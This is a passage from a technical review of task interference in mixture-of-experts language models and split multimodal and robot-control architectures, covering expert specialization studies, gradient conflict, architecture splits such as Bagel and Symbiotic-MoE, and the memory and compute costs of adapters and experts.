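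*MoEXViz* (2026), a tool for inspecting routing, reports much less overlap in expert use for the same OLMoE model. In the last layer, six of the eight top experts differed between biomedical and legal prompts, giving a Jaccard index of 0.14. The lowest value that Wang, Xu and colleagues report for OLMoE is 0.80. The two analyses use different prompts, and the contrast shows how much the measured overlap depends on which tokens a researcher counts.

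### Why similar tokens share experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain these patterns by the simplicity of the router. It is a single matrix $P$, so for two tokens with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$,

$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \le \|P\|\,\|h_i - h_j\|$$

Tokens with nearly the same vector must get nearly the same scores, and therefore usually the same experts. But the router's matrix can also give similar scores to very different vectors. A tighter version of this bound has been proved, and the pattern has been confirmed in five models. Routing therefore depends on what the vectors encode, which changes from layer to layer. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" went to largely the same experts in everyday text as in text about coding, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

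In that model, the experts used on a prompt were a poor predictor of those used on the answer. A difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon used nearly the same experts in late layers while the model read them, but expert use diverged once the model began to answer the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also removed all but 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, keeping those that a single hand-written paragraph used most. Loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but much more on the model's answers. They suspect the cause is the fixed opening that gpt-oss-20b gives its answers, and ERNIE-4.5, a model without long reasoning, did not show a comparable effect. Researchers who identify a committee from prompts alone may therefore overstate how much domains share experts.

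The content of a problem does not determine which experts an MoE model uses. In one study, 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems were run through three MoE models. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did.

### Languages

The clearest evidence that experts divide the inputs between them is specialization by language, which *OpenMoE* had already reported. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the three models with a standing committee. They call an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounts for more than a set share of the expert's use, after giving each language equal weight. Exclusive experts were common in early and late layers and rare in the middle. Related languages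 used similar experts.

They then masked the exclusive experts of one language at a time and tested the model on mathematics problems in eight languages. The table gives accuracy in percent on problems in the language whose experts they masked.

| Language | No masking | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 |
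| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 |

Masking one language's experts lowered accuracy in the other languages by an average of only 1.2 points in early layers and 0.3 points elsewhere. This control, which the committee experiment lacked, makes the link between the masked experts and their language much more convincing. In a case study with Chinese, masking early experts made the model misunderstand the question, while masking late ones made it mix languages in its answer.

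The division by language has clear limits. English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts, but performance fell little without them, so a language did not necessarily depend on the experts that only it used. German, Spanish and French had few exclusive experts and did well with shared ones, so a language evidently does not need its own experts to get strong results.

### Narrow operations and unrelated topics

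An expert may specialise in something much narrower than a subject. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, labelled every expert in 14 layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert, they found the 20 passages that produced its largest weighted outputs and asked a language model to label the expert's role in one sentence. A second language model used the label to separate ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which it was not. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms.

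Many of the labels describe narrow operations. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics, and another completes chemical terms after endings such as "-amine". An ERNIE expert continues phrases after "and" or "or". Some experts cover a subject, such as patents and legal text. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are neither broad specialists nor simple token processors.

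Their supporting measurements are weaker than the examples. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as strong support for narrow roles. Part of that gap is a mathematical artifact, because merging clusters can never make two distributions look more different. They also wrote test sentences for 30 OLMoE experts, and in most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the expected word. OLMoE uses eight experts per token, so this result shows little more than that the router selected the expert.

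Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that a single label misses most of what an expert does. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a token's vector as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, they found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They then grouped the descriptions of all the features into about 50 topics. If an expert had one coherent subject, its 20 features would fall in a single topic, while randomly assigned features would cover about 16.6. Experts averaged 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so they were less mixed than chance but closer to chance than to a single subject. One expert responded both to instructions in C code and to herbs and spices.

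Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation and give two reasons to expect it. First, a language has far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, and topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without being mixed up in one computation. Second, load balancing requires the router to use every expert even when a small training batch covers only a few subjects, so the router spreads each subject over many experts. They have not tested either cause by training a model.

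They also scored labels made with the method of Herbst and colleagues and got an average F1 of 0.31 on OLMoE, far below 0.8. Their test was harder, with 15 active passages for every 85 inactive ones. Answering "active" every time scores 0.26 on that test but 0.67 on a balanced one. The two studies also measured different things, since a label based on an expert's strongest outputs can be accurate for those outputs and still miss most of the tokens that the router sends to that expert.

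### Specialised neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, went one level further down, to the neurons. A neuron here is one entry of the widened vector inside an expert. For a set of texts $D$, they score neuron $i$ by the size of what it adds to the layer's output:

$$I_i(D) = \Big(\sum_{t\in D}\big(p(t)\,a_i(t)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}\,\|w_i\|$$

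Here $p(t)$ is the routing weight of the neuron's expert for token $t$, $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $w_i$ holds the weights that carry the activation to the output.

They applied this to six models, including OLMoE and four versions of Qwen, using chat, mathematics, medical, Chinese and code texts. In each layer they took the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%. Task format also mattered, since multiple-choice questions and free text on the same subject shared only about 35% on average. This adds to the doubt about conclusions that rest on multiple-choice prompts alone.

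These neurons are spread unevenly across mixed experts. For a given kind of text, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons that were important only for that kind. The share of tokens the router sent to those experts was also 4 to 26 percentage points higher for their own kind of text than for the others. An expert can therefore lean towards mathematics while still processing other kinds of text.

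Zhou and colleagues removed half of the neurons in the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The pruned model solved 4.0% of the problems on a programming test when they used 11 kinds of text to choose which neurons to keep, and 66.8% when they used only the five kinds that involve writing text. So the parameters that support programming are partly separate from those that support other abilities, but the separation does not follow the boundaries between experts.

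### What remains of the interference argument

Five of these studies examined versions of OLMoE, and their answers differ with the unit they chose:

| Study | What it compared | Result for OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Top eight experts for nine exam domains, at the last token | Nearly the same experts (Jaccard index 0.87) |
| *MoEXViz* | Top eight experts for biomedical and legal prompts, last layer | Two of eight in common |
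| Herbst and colleagues | Passages in which an expert's output is largest | Mostly one narrow role per expert |
| Lasy and colleagues | Features that predict when the router picks an expert | About 11 topics per expert |
| Zhou and colleagues | Top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text | 24% in common across kinds, 74% within a kind |

These results are compatible, but their implications for interference differ. The relative overlap from the analysis of routers is 1 when two tasks use the experts in the same way and 0 when they share none. If two tasks each used only their top eight experts, equally, sharing seven would give an overlap of 0.88, and the router would remove only an eighth of the relative interference on the experts. Sharing two would give 0.25, and the router would remove three-quarters. Real values for whole texts probably lie between these, and they vary with the layer and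 the tasks.

Tasks that share an expert may still interfere less than this overlap suggests. The loss gradient with respect to a neuron's output weights is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = p\,a_i\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is again the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A neuron that is nearly silent on a token barely changes because of it. If two kinds of text activate different neurons, they can train the same expert with little gradient conflict. But the same formula holds for an ordinary feed-forward network, with $p = 1$, so this protection does not need a router. Zhou and colleagues studied only MoE models and cannot say whether routing strengthens it.

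Herbst and colleagues offer some evidence that trained experts divide the work by task. Across 12 models, single neurons in MoE experts matched concepts such as parts of speech more cleanly than neurons in ordinary networks. However, they tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it and reported the best expert for each concept, and both choices favour the MoE models. None of these studies measured interference itself, which would require comparing the tasks' gradients expert by expert or retraining the model with and without a task.

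The claim that MoE reduces interference by giving each task its own experts is therefore not well supported for general-purpose language models. Languages with little training data come closest to fitting it. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that routing partly separates narrow operations and kinds of text, but how this separation affects interference is unknown.

Capacity is the best-supported explanation for why mixture-of-experts models perform well. Mixtral stores 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token, yet it matched or beat Llama 2 70B, an ordinary network that uses all 70 billion of its parameters, on most tests. It scored 70.6% against 69.9% on MMLU, and 40.2% against 29.3% on a programming test. Differences in training data may explain part of this. But Mixtral did well with almost no visible routing by subject, and Nandakumar and colleagues got about the same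 accuracy whether or not they forced routing to match tasks. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point out that capacity does require experts to differ from one another, since identical experts would waste the extra parameters. But experts can differ by word, grammatical role or operation, and several tasks can use all of them.

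## Splitting the architecture between kinds of task

A designer can decide in advance which weights each kind of task uses and select them with a fixed rule, such as one based on token type, instead of a learned router. This has become common in models that both answer questions about images and generate images.

A model can ignore most of the detail in a photograph when answering a question about it, because many photographs lead to the same answer, but when drawing from a description it has to supply all the detail, and many pictures would fit. Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models*, measured the resulting conflict in Janus-Pro, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that does both. The two tasks' gradients had an average cosine of −0.13. The first-order rule also predicted well how a generation step would change the understanding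 loss, with a correlation of 0.84 between the predicted and actual changes.

Joint training lowered the score on MMMU, a test of expert-level questions about images, from 38.5 to 36.3 compared with training on understanding alone. The score on GenEval, which measures how well generated images match their descriptions, fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. The language-model studies described earlier found little outright gradient conflict, so the case for separate weights is stronger for images.

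### How much to separate

The mildest separation gives each task its own image encoder, the network that turns an image into token vectors. For understanding, Janus-Pro uses SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. For generation, it uses a tokenizer that turns each patch of an image into one of 16,384 codes. The two tasks share everything after the encoders. Other designs also give each task its own feed-forward weights but share the attention weights, so the tasks process each token separately but gather information from other tokens in the same way.

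Mixture-of-Transformers, from Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Transformers*, goes further and separates the attention weights as well. Each token uses matrices that belong to its own modality $m_i$:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q^{m_i}, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K^{m_i}, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V^{m_i}$$

Attention still runs over the whole sequence, so an image token can attend to a text token even though different matrices produced the query and the key. There is no learned router, so routing cannot collapse. Each token needs as much computation as in an unsplit network, but the model stores a full set of weights for every modality.

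ByteDance's Bagel applies this design to tasks. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a Qwen2.5 language model. One handles text and the image tokens used for understanding, and the other handles the image tokens used for generation. Bagel also has two image encoders. It stores 14 billion parameters and uses 7 billion for each token.

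Other developers keep a language model intact and attach a separate image generator, which receives a small number of tokens from the language model. Deng and colleagues rejected this design because much of a long context may be lost when it is passed through so few tokens. *G$^2$TR* (2026) describes InternVL-U as combining separate image encoders with a specialised generation head on top of an existing image-and-text model.

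### Splitting during pre-training

Liang and colleagues trained split and unsplit models from scratch and compared how much computation each needed to reach the same performance. When images were represented as discrete codes, a 7-billion-parameter split model needed 55.8% of the training computation that the unsplit model needed. When the models learned to generate images by removing noise, the split model matched the unsplit one on images with about a third of the computation, but its text performance improved little or not at all. They suggest that giving images their own training objective had already removed much of the interference with text.

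The experiments partly rule out the possibility that the split model does better only because it stores more parameters, and not because it reduces conflict between modalities. An MoE with a learned router and four feed-forward experts stored more parameters than the split model but did worse on images and speech.

In a further test on a model with 880 million active parameters, separating the feed-forward weights brought the largest gain. Separating the attention matrices as well saved about another 33% of the computation for images and 10% for text, while separating the normalisation weights made almost no difference. In a model that handled text, images and speech, sharing weights between any two of them raised the loss.

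Deng and colleagues ran a similar comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, with four generation examples for every understanding example. The fully split model had the lowest loss, ahead of both an unsplit model and one with separate feed-forward weights. The gap was clear for generation and smaller for understanding, where the loss fluctuated more. They conclude that the two objectives may pull the weights towards different regions, at least at this size. However, the unsplit model stored only about half as many parameters as the fully split one, so its higher loss could come from conflict between the objectives or from a shortage of capacity. The translation results showed that such shortages matter less in larger networks.

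### Separate weights can still receive the other task's gradients

Even a full split does not isolate the tasks. Suppose an image token $i$ gives text token $t$ the attention share $\alpha_{it}$. Its attention output is then $o_i = \sum_t \alpha_{it} v_t$, and the text tokens' values $v_t$ come from the text matrix $W_V^{\text{text}}$. The gradient of the generation loss with respect to that matrix therefore contains the term

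$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{image}}\;\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}} \alpha_{it}\, x_t^{\top}\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $o_i$. As long as image tokens attend to the description they illustrate, learning to draw changes the weights that read text, unless the developer blocks this path.

The split can also block useful transfer between tasks. In *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out that Bagel's generation branch learns only from the generation loss, although the understanding branch captures much more of what images mean. They froze the understanding branch, gave it the generation branch's representations of partly noisy images, and trained the generation branch so that the frozen branch could caption the images and predict their visual features. They used newly written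 captions because, with the original prompts, the model seemed to store the prompt in the image representation and copy it back.

After 5,000 steps, Bagel's score on GenEval2, a revised version of GenEval, rose from 71.7 to 75.1, and its score on an image-editing test rose from 6.52 to 7.17. Its understanding could not get worse because the weights for that task were frozen. The result suggests that the full split had left useful transfer between the tasks unused.

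### Symbiotic-MoE

Adding image generation to a finished model is harder than training both tasks from the start, because the model can lose abilities it already has. In *Symbiotic-MoE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a 30-billion-parameter MoE model from Tencent that understood text and images. They ran it on MMLU and on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, and counted how often it used each expert. In each of the 47 MoE layers, they kept the 96 most-used of the 128 experts for understanding text and images and assigned the other 32 to generation. Each token goes to one of the two groups according to its type, and that group's router then chooses experts within it. Each router starts with the matching part of the original router's matrix. The model also has shared experts, which still process every token.

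Two further measures protect the model's old abilities. First, the generation experts and their router train with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, while all the understanding weights and the shared experts use $10^{-6}$. Second, during a 500-step warm-up, generation tokens pass through the shared experts, but the gradients from those tokens do not update these experts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues call this gradient shielding. After the warm-up, these gradients reach the shared experts at a tenth of their size. Without the shielding, MMLU and OCRBench scores dropped sharply during the warm-up.

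They compared this system with four others. The first trained on understanding alone, and the second was a standard MoE that trained on both tasks without dividing the experts. The third divided the experts 96 to 32 but removed the shared experts, and the fourth also separated the attention matrices, as Bagel does. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better, and T2I-CompBench measures how well images follow complex prompts.

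| Training | MMLU | OCRBench | FID | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.697 | 845 | – | – |
| Understanding only | 0.405 | 662 | – | – |
| Standard MoE | 0.308 | 571 | 26.27 | 0.36 |
| Split experts | 0.392 | 583 | 19.87 | 0.43 |
| Split experts and attention matrices | 0.396 | 590 | 18.42 | 0.45 |
| Symbiotic-MoE | 0.507 | 768 | 13.65 | 0.49 |

Symbiotic-MoE had the best scores of the trained models on both tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to generate images improves understanding, because Symbiotic-MoE beat the model trained on understanding alone. But every trained model did much worse than the original. Training on understanding alone lowered the MMLU score by 0.29, while Symbiotic-MoE's score fell by 0.19. Generation training therefore went along with a smaller loss on MMLU, but no gain over the original model.

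Both split baselines also lack the original model's shared experts, a disadvantage that has little to do with splitting. Removing these experts, before any training, lowered the original model's MMLU score from 0.697 to 0.460, so the baselines' low scores are weak evidence against separate weights. Dividing the experts 96 to 32 while keeping the shared ones lowered the score much less, to 0.601.

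Step size may explain another part of the gap. Scores collapsed even when the model trained on understanding alone at a step size of $10^{-4}$. Liu, Zhang and colleagues present the two step sizes as part of their own method, which suggests that the baselines used only one. If so, the standard MoE's drop to 0.308 could be largely due to steps too big for the pretrained weights. The scores also depend on when in the run they were measured. The understanding-only model has an MMLU score of 0.52 in the training curves and 0.405 in the main comparison, and the training length is given as both 30,000 and 100,000 steps.

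Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tried separating text, image understanding and generation into three groups of experts. Before any training, the MMLU score fell to 0.244 with 32 experts for text and to 0.234 with 44, about the same as guessing among four options. Most of the drop probably comes from having too few experts, because MMLU contains only text and a two-way split that left 32 experts for understanding also scored just 0.285. The researchers instead attribute the drop to cutting connections between text and vision. The OCRBench results support that explanation better, since the score was 532 when text and image understanding shared 32 experts and 109 when each had its own 32.

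### Groups of experts with a learned choice

Zhang and Tang's UniDecouple also divides experts by task, but a router chooses the group for each token. It builds on Janus-Pro and keeps one set of attention weights. Each layer has two experts for understanding, two for generation and one shared expert, whose output has a fixed weight of 0.2. A second router chooses one expert within the selected group. Training pushes the first router towards the group that matches the task, but it may choose the other.

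Training took only a few hundred steps. For the first 200, the feed-forward weights trained separately for each task, with attention frozen. For the next 400, LoRA adapters and the routers trained on both tasks together. Zhang and Tang then compared different ways of splitting the same model, with the group fixed by the task label:

| Version | MMMU | MM-Vet | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Janus-Pro | 36.3 | 39.8 | 0.73 |
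| Separate attention | 36.4 | 39.7 | 0.71 |
| Separate feed-forward weights | 36.9 | 41.8 | 0.73 |
| Both separate | 35.7 | 39.1 | 0.69 |
| UniDecouple | 41.7 | 46.7 | 0.76 |

On MM-Vet, a test of complex questions about images, separating both parts gave the worst results, the opposite of what Liang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues found. Zhang and Tang suggest that separate attention weights need more data or longer training to help. This is plausible, since the other two studies trained their models on far more data.

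A fixed split may not have helped. When Zhang and Tang fine-tuned Janus-Pro on the same data with an ordinary LoRA adapter and no split, it scored 37.4 on MMMU and 0.74 on GenEval, slightly above the version with separate feed-forward weights.

UniDecouple's larger gain depended on combining the learned choice with the shared expert. The MMMU score was 37.6 with the learned choice but no shared expert, and 37.2 with the shared expert but groups fixed by the task label. The learned router agreed with the task label in only about 76% of its choices, yet it beat routing by the task label on every test, so some tokens seem to benefit from the other task's experts. This fits the gradients, which conflicted for 68% of the pairs of understanding and generation tokens and helped each other for the other 32%. Extra capacity may also account for part of the gain, because UniDecouple stores 2.8 billion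 parameters and Janus-Pro stores 1.5 billion, although both use about 1.5 billion per token.

### Does splitting remove the conflict?

*AIA* (2025) examines how splitting affects attention between modalities. In each layer, it measures the share of attention that image tokens give to text during generation, and the share that goes to image tokens during understanding. Across models from the unsplit Emu3 to Bagel, layers with a high share for one task tended to have a low share for the other. This negative correlation persisted however far developers had split the model, but with more splitting, each task's pattern came to resemble that of a model built for that task alone.

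The study concludes that splitting leaves the conflict in place and makes each task behave more like its single-task version. The observation is useful, but a negative correlation between attention patterns is not itself interference, because two tasks can use a layer differently without harming each other if the input identifies the task, as in the one-weight network with a task label. *AIA* notes that such patterns may be the correct behaviour for a model that does both tasks.

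Its experiment tests the idea more directly, by adding a training penalty that pushes the attention shares in each layer towards those of strong single-task models, without any new weights. In the 8-billion-parameter Emu3, MMMU rose from 31.6 to 35.7 and GenEval from 0.60 to 0.67, compared with the same fine-tuning without the penalty. In the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, MMMU rose from 40.7 to 42.1 and GenEval from 0.80 to 0.81. A model can therefore get some of the benefit of splitting without being split. Bagel still scored well above both models, with 55.3 on MMMU and 0.88 on GenEval, though it also had different training data and twice the stored parameters.

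Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layers*, looked for the conflict in a different place. Some models generate an image as a sequence of tokens, row by row from the top. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over these tokens,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_t \delta_t\, h_t^{\top}$$

where $h_t$ is the matrix's input at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the gradient with respect to its output. They divided the sequence into 16 stretches, added up the terms for each, and compared every partial gradient with the understanding gradient. In Show-o, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the average cosine was −0.18 for the first quarter of the image and −0.02 for the last. In Janus-Pro the values were −0.11 and −0.01. Early tokens fix the overall layout, which probably draws on the same knowledge of image content as understanding does.

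This allows a narrower remedy than a split. They applied gradient projection only to the six stretches of Show-o's sequence with the most conflict, and compared this with separate adapters for the two tasks in the early and late layers. Every version had 12.6 million trainable parameters. MME is a test of image perception.

| Training of Show-o | MME | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks, fully shared adapter | 1339 | 0.550 |
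| Separate adapters in early and late layers | 1397 | 0.603 |
| Projection at six chosen positions | 1418 | 0.627 |
| Projection at six random positions | 1364 | 0.574 |
| Separate adapters and projection at chosen positions | 1424 | 0.632 |
| One task only | 1431 | 0.641 |

Projection at the right positions beat separate adapters and nearly matched training on one task. The benefits of the two remedies mostly overlap, though Jiang, Luo and colleagues call them complementary. Separate adapters gained 58 points on MME, projection 79, and the two together 85. Fine detail in the images was about 4% worse with projection than with separate adapters, by an FID score computed on fine detail alone. On the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, projection led separate adapters by only 8 points on MME. The study leaves little doubt that shared weights can do well on both tasks during fine-tuning, but it did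 not test pre-training from scratch, where Liang and colleagues found the clearest gains from splitting.

### Robot models that stop the gradient

The same problem is more severe in robot control. A vision-language-action model starts from a pretrained model of images and text and learns to output a robot's movements. In the π0 model from the company Physical Intelligence, a smaller action expert with its own weights attends to the pretrained model's tokens and produces continuous movements. π0 runs about ten times a second, compared with 1.3 times for a version that outputs movements as tokens.

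Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that this split damaged the pretrained model. The action expert starts from random weights, and its gradients flow into the pretrained part through attention. Training became slower and the robot followed instructions less well. When told to put a spoon in a bin, a robot running π0 picked up a piece of trash instead. With the pretrained weights frozen, the robot succeeded at 0% of the tasks, because those weights had not been trained on robot data.

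Their solution, knowledge insulation, stops the action expert's gradient from reaching the pretrained weights but still lets those weights learn. The action expert treats the pretrained model's keys and values as constants, so the term derived above is zero for the pretrained weights. Those weights learn instead by predicting the same movements as discrete tokens and by training on ordinary image-and-text data. When the robot runs, only the action expert produces movements, so control stays fast. Separate weights alone did not protect the pretrained model, and isolating it completely left it unable to learn the new task.

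*Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) reports that a later model, π0.6, keeps this gradient stop and retains its ability to follow language while both parts train together. The earlier π0.5 trained in two phases instead of using the stop, first on discrete tokens and then jointly, and it also kept this ability better than π0. Training in phases can therefore provide some of the same protection as the gradient stop. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that action experts that produce continuous movements are now the default in frontier systems.

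### Separate models for thinking and direct answers

The most complete split is to train a separate model for each kind of task. In April 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3, whose models could either reason at length before answering or answer directly. In July 2025 the team said it would train separate models for the two modes to get the best quality from each. DeepSeek did the reverse in August 2025, combining both modes in one model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Qwen returned to a single model with a switch between modes in Qwen3.5, from February 2026. These decisions are weak evidence for or against splitting, because they also depend on the cost of training and running two models.

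## What separation costs in memory, speed and upkeep

Two models take more resources to store and run than one, but how much more depends on what has to fit in memory at the same time. Stored parameters are all the parameters a system keeps, and active parameters are the ones it uses for one token. Training memory must hold the weights, their gradients, the optimiser's running averages and the activations (the numbers each layer produces for each token) at once. A module can add a lot to one of these three measures and almost nothing to another.

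### Memory and computation in training

An optimiser such as Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter it trains, one of the gradient and one of its square. In their forgetting experiment, Shi and colleagues kept the adapters and these averages in 32-bit precision, or four bytes per number. Adding a 32-bit gradient brings the total to 16 bytes for each trainable parameter. A frozen parameter takes only two bytes, for its 16-bit weight.

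Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion weights, so training all of them at that precision takes about 512 gigabytes before activations. With a rank-32 adapter, the frozen weights take 64 gigabytes and the adapter's 273 million parameters take 4.4 gigabytes. Separate adapters can be trained one at a time, so adding more does not raise peak memory. Freezing the base saves little activation memory, because each adapter needs the same layer inputs that its frozen matrix would need if it were trained.

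Freezing saves less computation than memory. In full fine-tuning, each weight takes part in three multiplications per token: one in the forward pass, one to carry the gradient back to the layer's input, and one to compute the weight's own gradient. Each comes with an addition, which makes $6P$ operations for $P$ weights. Frozen weights skip the last step, so training an adapter with $P_r$ weights takes

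$$4P + 6P_r$$

operations per token. For a rank-32 adapter on Qwen3-32B this is about two-thirds of the cost of full fine-tuning, leaving aside the products inside attention, which cost the same in both cases.

Separate adapters can lose this saving by processing the same text several times. Each of WeAct's three adapters trains with the earlier stages of a job as context, so together they processed 2.06 times as many tokens as the single shared adapter. Shi and colleagues report that the three adapters still used 7.3% less computation than full fine-tuning, which made five passes through its data while the adapters made two or three. With three passes, full fine-tuning would have needed about 92 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 143 × 10¹⁸ for the adapters.

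MoE layers and split architectures don't get these savings when they train from scratch, because every expert or branch needs gradients and running averages even if most tokens never use it. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model like Bagel, which stores 14 billion parameters and uses seven billion per token, needs 224 gigabytes of training memory, compared with 112 for a seven-billion-parameter model. The table compares each design with one shared network that has the same number of active parameters.

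| Design | Stored parameters | Active parameters | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter per task | Slightly higher with each task | Higher by one adapter | Far below full fine-tuning |
| MoE | Higher with each expert | Higher only by the router | Higher in proportion to stored parameters |
| Split architecture | Higher by a full branch per kind of task | Unchanged | Higher with every branch that trains |

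### Growth with the number of tasks

A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ on a $d \times k$ matrix has $r(d+k)$ parameters. On a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 parameters, which is 0.78% of the matrix's 16.8 million weights, so 128 such adapters are as large as the matrix. In general, $d/(2r)$ adapters of rank $r$ have as many parameters as a $d \times d$ matrix.

Shi and colleagues' figures allow the same calculation for a whole model. An adapter for Qwen3-32B has 8.546 million parameters per unit of rank, so about 117 adapters of rank 32 have as many parameters as the base model. One such adapter for each of the 300 capabilities in the earlier example would bring the total to 82 billion parameters, 2.6 times the base. Stored as 16-bit files, they would take 164 gigabytes, which is cheap on disk. A server needs fast memory only for the adapters that current requests use.

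*TT-LoRA MoE* (Kunwar, Vu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the linear growth but makes each adapter much smaller. It reshapes the update to a weight matrix into an array with many short dimensions and stores it as a tensor train, a chain of small blocks. For example, 4096 is 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, so a 4096 × 4096 update can become an array with eight dimensions of size 8. A chain with inner width 8 then needs two end blocks of 64 numbers and six middle blocks of 512, or 3,200 in total, which is 2.4% of the rank-16 adapter. The paper reports using 2% of LoRA's parameters in its experiments. The adapters stay frozen after training, and a router picks one for each input.

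Sharing parts of the adapters also slows the growth. *MoORE* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists the parameter counts of several such designs. In MTL-LoRA, for example, all tasks share the matrix $A$ and a fixed set of $M$ matrices $B_m$, and each task adds only an $r \times r$ matrix and $M$ routing weights. At rank 16 with $M = 8$, a new task adds 264 parameters per adapted matrix. But because all tasks train the same $A$ and $B_m$, this design gives up the isolation that separate adapters provide.

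Progressive neural networks, a design from 2016, show how fast stored parameters can grow without such economies. For each new task they add a whole new network and freeze the old ones. Lateral connections feed every earlier network's layers into the new one, so that it can reuse what they learned. If these connections are full-size matrices, the $k$-th network needs one matrix of its own and $k-1$ lateral ones at each layer. For $K$ tasks the total is

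$$1 + 2 + \dots + K = \frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

matrices per layer. The next table gives the total size, in multiples of one 4096 × 4096 matrix, including the shared base where there is one.

| Design | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 300 tasks | Isolates tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter parts (MTL-LoRA, 8 heads) | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | No |
| Tensor-train adapter per task | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.06 | Yes |
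| Rank-16 adapter per task | 1.08 | 1.78 | 3.34 | Yes |
| Full branch per task | 10 | 100 | 300 | Yes |
| Progressive networks | 55 | 5,050 | 45,150 | Yes |

Memory use therefore rules out full branches for hundreds of fine-grained tasks, but it is a weak reason to avoid small adapters. The sizes don't measure how well each design learns, and a very small adapter may lack the capacity for a demanding task.

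### What an MoE model must keep ready

The open-weight MoE models of late 2026 store roughly 10 to 27 times as many parameters as they use for one token. The largest in the following table is Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made it by further training an earlier model with 104 billion active parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The sizes for Large 4, from the Paris company Mistral, come from Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The other figures come from the developers' own reports: *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) on a Korean government-backed model, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*.

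| Model | Stored | Active | Active share | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 1,376 GB | 344 GB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% | 1,100 GB | 275 GB |
| Indic reasoning model | 31.75 billion | 3.31 billion | 10% | 64 GB | 16 GB |

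In the Indic model, experts hold 29.8 billion of the 31.75 billion stored parameters, and each token uses 1.84 billion of those expert parameters. The model's active total is larger because it also includes attention and other parts that every token uses.

The router may choose any expert for the next token, so a fast system has to keep all of them in GPU memory. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least eight GPUs with 192 gigabytes each for the weights alone. Serving many users at once makes it harder to leave experts out of GPU memory. If a layer picks eight of 256 experts for each token and spreads its choices evenly among them, one token uses about 3% of the experts, but 100 unrelated tokens use about 96%.

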